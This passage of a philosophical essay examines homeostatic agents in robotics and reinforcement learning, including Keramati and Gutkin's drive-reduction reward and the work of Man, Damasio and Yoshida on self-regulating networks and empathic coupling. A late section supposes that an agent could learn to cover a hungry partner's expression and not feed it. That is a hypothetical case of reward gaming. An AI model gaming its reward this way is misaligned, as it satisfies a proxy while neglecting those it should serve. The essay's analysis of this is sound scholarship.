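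Di Paolo later suggested looking for the individual in habits, which might be autonomous identities beyond the organism. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) defines a cognitive system's identity by operational closure and returns to the robots with inverted vision. Approaching lights usually keeps these robots' neurons within bounds, which leaves the connections unchanged, so the robot goes on approaching lights. If the robot stops finding lights, the connections that produced the habit start to change. The habit therefore helps to produce what it depends on, rather like the habits of Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, but the bounds that hold this loop together still come from outside it.

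### Reward as relief from a need

The homeostat has no memory of which settings helped. Reinforcement learning adds this kind of memory, because an agent learns to repeat actions that have brought it reward. The designer usually decides what counts as a reward, but in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) derive it from the body's needs.

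Their theory describes an animal's condition by variables such as its temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point, the ideal value. Let *h*ᵢ be the present value of a variable and *s*ᵢ its set point. The animal's drive is

*D* = (∑ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*),

where the sum covers all the variables, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome is the reduction in drive it brings:

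*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

If a single variable has a set point of 10, and *n* and *m* are both 1, drive is the variable's distance from 10. A meal that raises the variable from 4 to 7 lowers drive from 6 to 3, which gives a reward of 3. The same meal eaten at 10 raises the variable to 13 and drive from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. The value of food therefore depends on the condition of the animal that eats it.

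With these settings, going from 7 to 10 earns the same reward as going from 4 to 7, but food should be worth more to a hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin achieve this by making *n* larger than *m*, and both larger than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, drive is the square of the distance, so going from 4 to 7 earns 27, while going from 7 to 10 earns only 9.

They also prove that an agent that maximises its reward over time keeps its variables as close as possible to their set points, provided that it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the route wouldn't matter. Suppose drive is again plain distance, and an animal can get from 4 to 10 by going through 7 or by first dropping to 0. The direct route gives rewards of 3 and 3, and the detour gives −4 and 10, so both add up to 6. If a reward is worth only nine tenths as much one step later, the direct route is worth 5.7 and the detour 5.

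An agent of this kind can also act before anything has gone wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a signal before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the researchers gave the signal without the ethanol on the ninth day, the animals became warmer than normal, because they had learned to counteract the cooling in advance. A simulated agent that could either warm itself or do nothing learned the same response from changes in drive alone. The homeostat couldn't have done this, since its settings change only after a needle has gone out of bounds.

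This is much closer to the enactive picture than a score for finding lights. But the detour in the example passes through 0, where the animal dies if the variable is its energy reserve. In the formula, 0 is only a larger deviation than 4. Drive measures distance from the set point, not nearness to a fatal limit, so an animal that dies at 3 and one that can survive at 1 have the same drive at 4. This hardly matters in a theory of animals, because their bodies fail at some point whether or not the theory includes it. A simulated agent has only what the programmer puts in, and the formula includes a set point but no limit at which the agent dies.

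### Soft skin and a changeable learning rate

In "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed robots that would have soft, vulnerable bodies and need to look after themselves. They suggested that such a robot could have an equivalent of feelings, which would register the state of its body and guide its behaviour, and that this might help it cope with a changing world.

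If a robot's skin can tear, nobody has to specify how much damage it can survive, because enough damage will stop it working whatever its program contains. In this respect the proposal improves on every simulation. But a bicycle tyre can also tear, so being able to tear is not enough for constitutive autonomy. The robot would also have to make or repair its skin, and the machinery that did the repairs would have to depend on the skin in turn.

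Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried a version of the idea in software in *Need is All You Need*. Their neural network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and its learning rate, which determines how much each example changes its connections, serves as its bodily condition. If the rate is too low, the network adapts too slowly when things change, and if it is too high, new examples disrupt what it has already learned. At regular intervals, for example every hundred digits, the network can "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises the rate, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowers it. The network tests its present rate and the altered rate on recently seen digits, and ingests the current digit only if the altered rate gives better accuracy.

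The researchers then made the world unstable by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After a swap of 0 and 9, for instance, every picture of a 0 counted as a 9 and had the effect of a 9. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was the most accurate, and the self-regulating one was only slightly worse up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. Man and colleagues didn't compare it with standard methods that adjust learning automatically, such as Adam.

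Man and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Di Paolo's robot, as "outside-in", because designers chose an arbitrary value, programmed the system to keep it within a range, and called it homeostatic. Their own variable, the network's learning rate, is less arbitrary because the network has to recognise digits to control it, and a bad learning rate makes the network worse at recognising digits.

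That is the intention, but in the published pseudocode the change in learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, not the actual digit. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, it gets the increase that an 8 would have brought. It can therefore never poison itself by misreading a digit, because the effect always matches the digit it predicted. The network may succeed simply because it regularly tests whether a slightly different learning rate works better. A network that chose at random whether to try a higher or lower rate might do just as well, and comparing the two would show whether the supposed vulnerability contributes anything.

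Man and colleagues write that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game", but their network keeps running however badly it performs, as long as someone leaves the computer on. The procedure that compares the two rates doesn't depend on the network's accuracy either, so the network adjusts what it protects but doesn't produce the means of adjusting it.

They also ask what could go wrong with robots designed for self-preservation. Their solution, from the 2019 proposal, is to give the robots more feelings so that they can understand others' self-interest and empathize with them.

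### When one hungry agent feeds another

Man's later work with Naoto Yoshida suggests that understanding would not be enough. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) started from experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a neighbour that had none. They simulated two agents, a possessor with access to food and a partner without. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a one-in-ten chance of becoming low, and it stays low until the agent eats. The possessor can eat or pass food to the partner, and the partner can do nothing. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

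The possessor learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the reduction in its drive, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. In some conditions Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by adding half the partner's drive to the possessor's:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 *D*(partner).

They compared four conditions, with 20 training runs of each.

| Condition | Can the possessor observe the partner's energy? | Does the partner's drive add to its own? | What the possessor learned |
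|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low |

Both agents survived for long periods only when their drives were coupled. The same was true in two more complicated worlds. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to reach the partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent that ran too low on energy or had an accident could not move until the other fed it. Yoshida and Man show a coupled agent fetching food for its stranded partner, which can then move again.

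The result in the simplest world follows from how Yoshida and Man set it up. As they point out, eating is always the best action for a possessor that regulates only its own energy. Observing the partner's hunger can't change this, because the hunger doesn't affect the reward. The simulation is still a clear model of the man who befriends a widow for her savings.

In the simplest world, the run also ends for the possessor when the partner starves, so the possessor's survival depends on feeding the partner. Yet without coupling it never learned to do so, even when it could see the partner's energy. The reward measures only changes in drive, so a possessor that is well fed when the run ends has lost nothing by that measure. The event that ends its activity therefore isn't bad for it, and it learns to avoid only the low number that its designers declared to be bad.

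Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a feedback loop in which an agent's worsening condition makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. By this definition, the possessor in the simplest world isn't vulnerable, because it can eat just as easily with low energy as with high. The agents in the field are vulnerable because they can become too weak to fetch food. But they stop moving because of a rule in the program that takes effect at an energy of −0.7, not because anything in them has run down.

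### Reading a partner's face

In these simulations, the program gave the possessor direct access to the partner's energy level, or added the partner's drive to its own. Animals have to judge others' states from what they show, so Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy level. The possessor sees its own expression and senses its own energy level, so it can learn to infer energy from expression. It then uses the partner's expression to estimate how hungry the partner is.

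This worked, but again only with coupling. When the possessor carried food along a row, both agents survived for about 350 steps on average if the possessor only read the partner's state. They survived for about 2,150 steps when its drive was coupled to its estimate of the partner's need, and for 2,600 to 2,800 with both kinds of empathy. Coupling also helped when the possessor had never learned to read expressions and its estimates came from a random network. The agents then survived for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps, with a lot of variation between runs. Yoshida and Man can't fully explain this result, but it means that a partner's longer survival isn't by itself evidence that the possessor has understood its needs.

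The possessor learns to read its partner from its own case, roughly as enactivists would expect a creature with needs to learn about the needs of others. This works because both agents have the same fixed network for producing expressions. If the partner expressed hunger the way the possessor expresses being full, the possessor would confidently misread it, like an observer who mistakes happy hand-flapping for distress.

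### Feeding a partner or covering its face

The possessor helps its partner because Yoshida and Man wired the partner's hunger into the possessor's drive, with a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0, the help disappears. With a negative weight, the partner's hunger would be rewarding, so the possessor would have an incentive to let it starve. The possessor's own needs give no reason to prefer one weight over another.

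But natural selection made parents care about their children, and that is still concern for the child. So the origin of the coupling between an agent's drive and its partner's state can't tell us whether the agent is concerned for its partner. We also need to know what the agent's behaviour is directed at. An agent that has food might be acting to feed its partner or to lower its own drive. The two aims can't be separated in the 2024 simulations, because only food lowers the partner's share of the drive.

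In the 2025 version, the possessor's drive includes its estimate of the partner's hunger, which it gets from the partner's expression. If Yoshida and Man added an action that covered this expression with a contented one, taking that action would lower the possessor's drive as much as feeding the partner. If it also took fewer steps than fetching food, a possessor that maximises its reward should learn to do it. By contrast, Mencius's man who sees a child about to fall into a well wouldn't be satisfied by blocking out the child's cries.

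In 1981, Daniel Batson and colleagues tried something similar with people. Students watched a young woman who appeared to be getting painful electric shocks, and were offered the chance to take her place. Those who felt little empathy for her tended to help if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but not if they could leave. Those who felt more empathy mostly helped even when they were free to go. Researchers still argue about whether these students had some subtler selfish motive, such as avoiding guilt. Even so, they wanted more than to stop watching, and nothing in the possessor's reward would make it different from the students who left.

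A designer could make covering the expression useless by basing the reward on the partner's real energy, as in the 2024 version, so that the possessor would have to feed its partner. But the designer would be guaranteeing this by keeping the measurement out of the possessor's reach, and the possessor would still be indifferent to how its drive was reduced.

### Whether the designer matters

Functionalists hold that a state counts as mental because of the part it plays in a system's causal organisation. On this view, it doesn't matter that an engineer chose the set points, so long as they now work as an organism's needs do. Enactivists have little reason to disagree, since their account doesn't depend on how a system came about. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a genome they had synthesised into a bacterial cell, which went on to feed and divide. Things could go well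 or badly for that cell even though people had planned its genome.

The reply is sound, but it applies only once the organisation is in place. The designers of the synthetic cell had finished their work when it began to live, whereas the agents in Yoshida and Man's field still depend on the designers' rule at every step. An agent with an energy of −0.8 is immobile only as long as the program checks the number and ignores the agent's attempts to move. If Yoshida and Man put the agent into a battery-powered robot, they could delete the rule and the robot would still stop when its battery ran out.

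A functionalist might object that the rules of a simulated world are its laws of nature, and that an agent in it can no more escape them than we can escape chemistry. This fairly describes a glider in the Game of Life, which is nothing but squares on the grid. But the network that chooses the possessor's actions isn't made of anything in the possessor's world. When the possessor starves, the world resets and the same network starts again. This happens many times during training, and the network gets better at its task as a result.

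This leaves open the case of an agent that is part of its world in the way a glider is and must also find the materials to keep its controller going. Such an agent would meet both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements without being alive in any ordinary sense. An enactivist could exclude it only by insisting on metabolism. In his 2005 paper on adaptivity, Di Paolo declined to settle whether metabolism is required. If it is, the agent would need a chemistry of its own, which programming could not replace. Otherwise, engineers could in principle supply what Yoshida and Man's agents lack.
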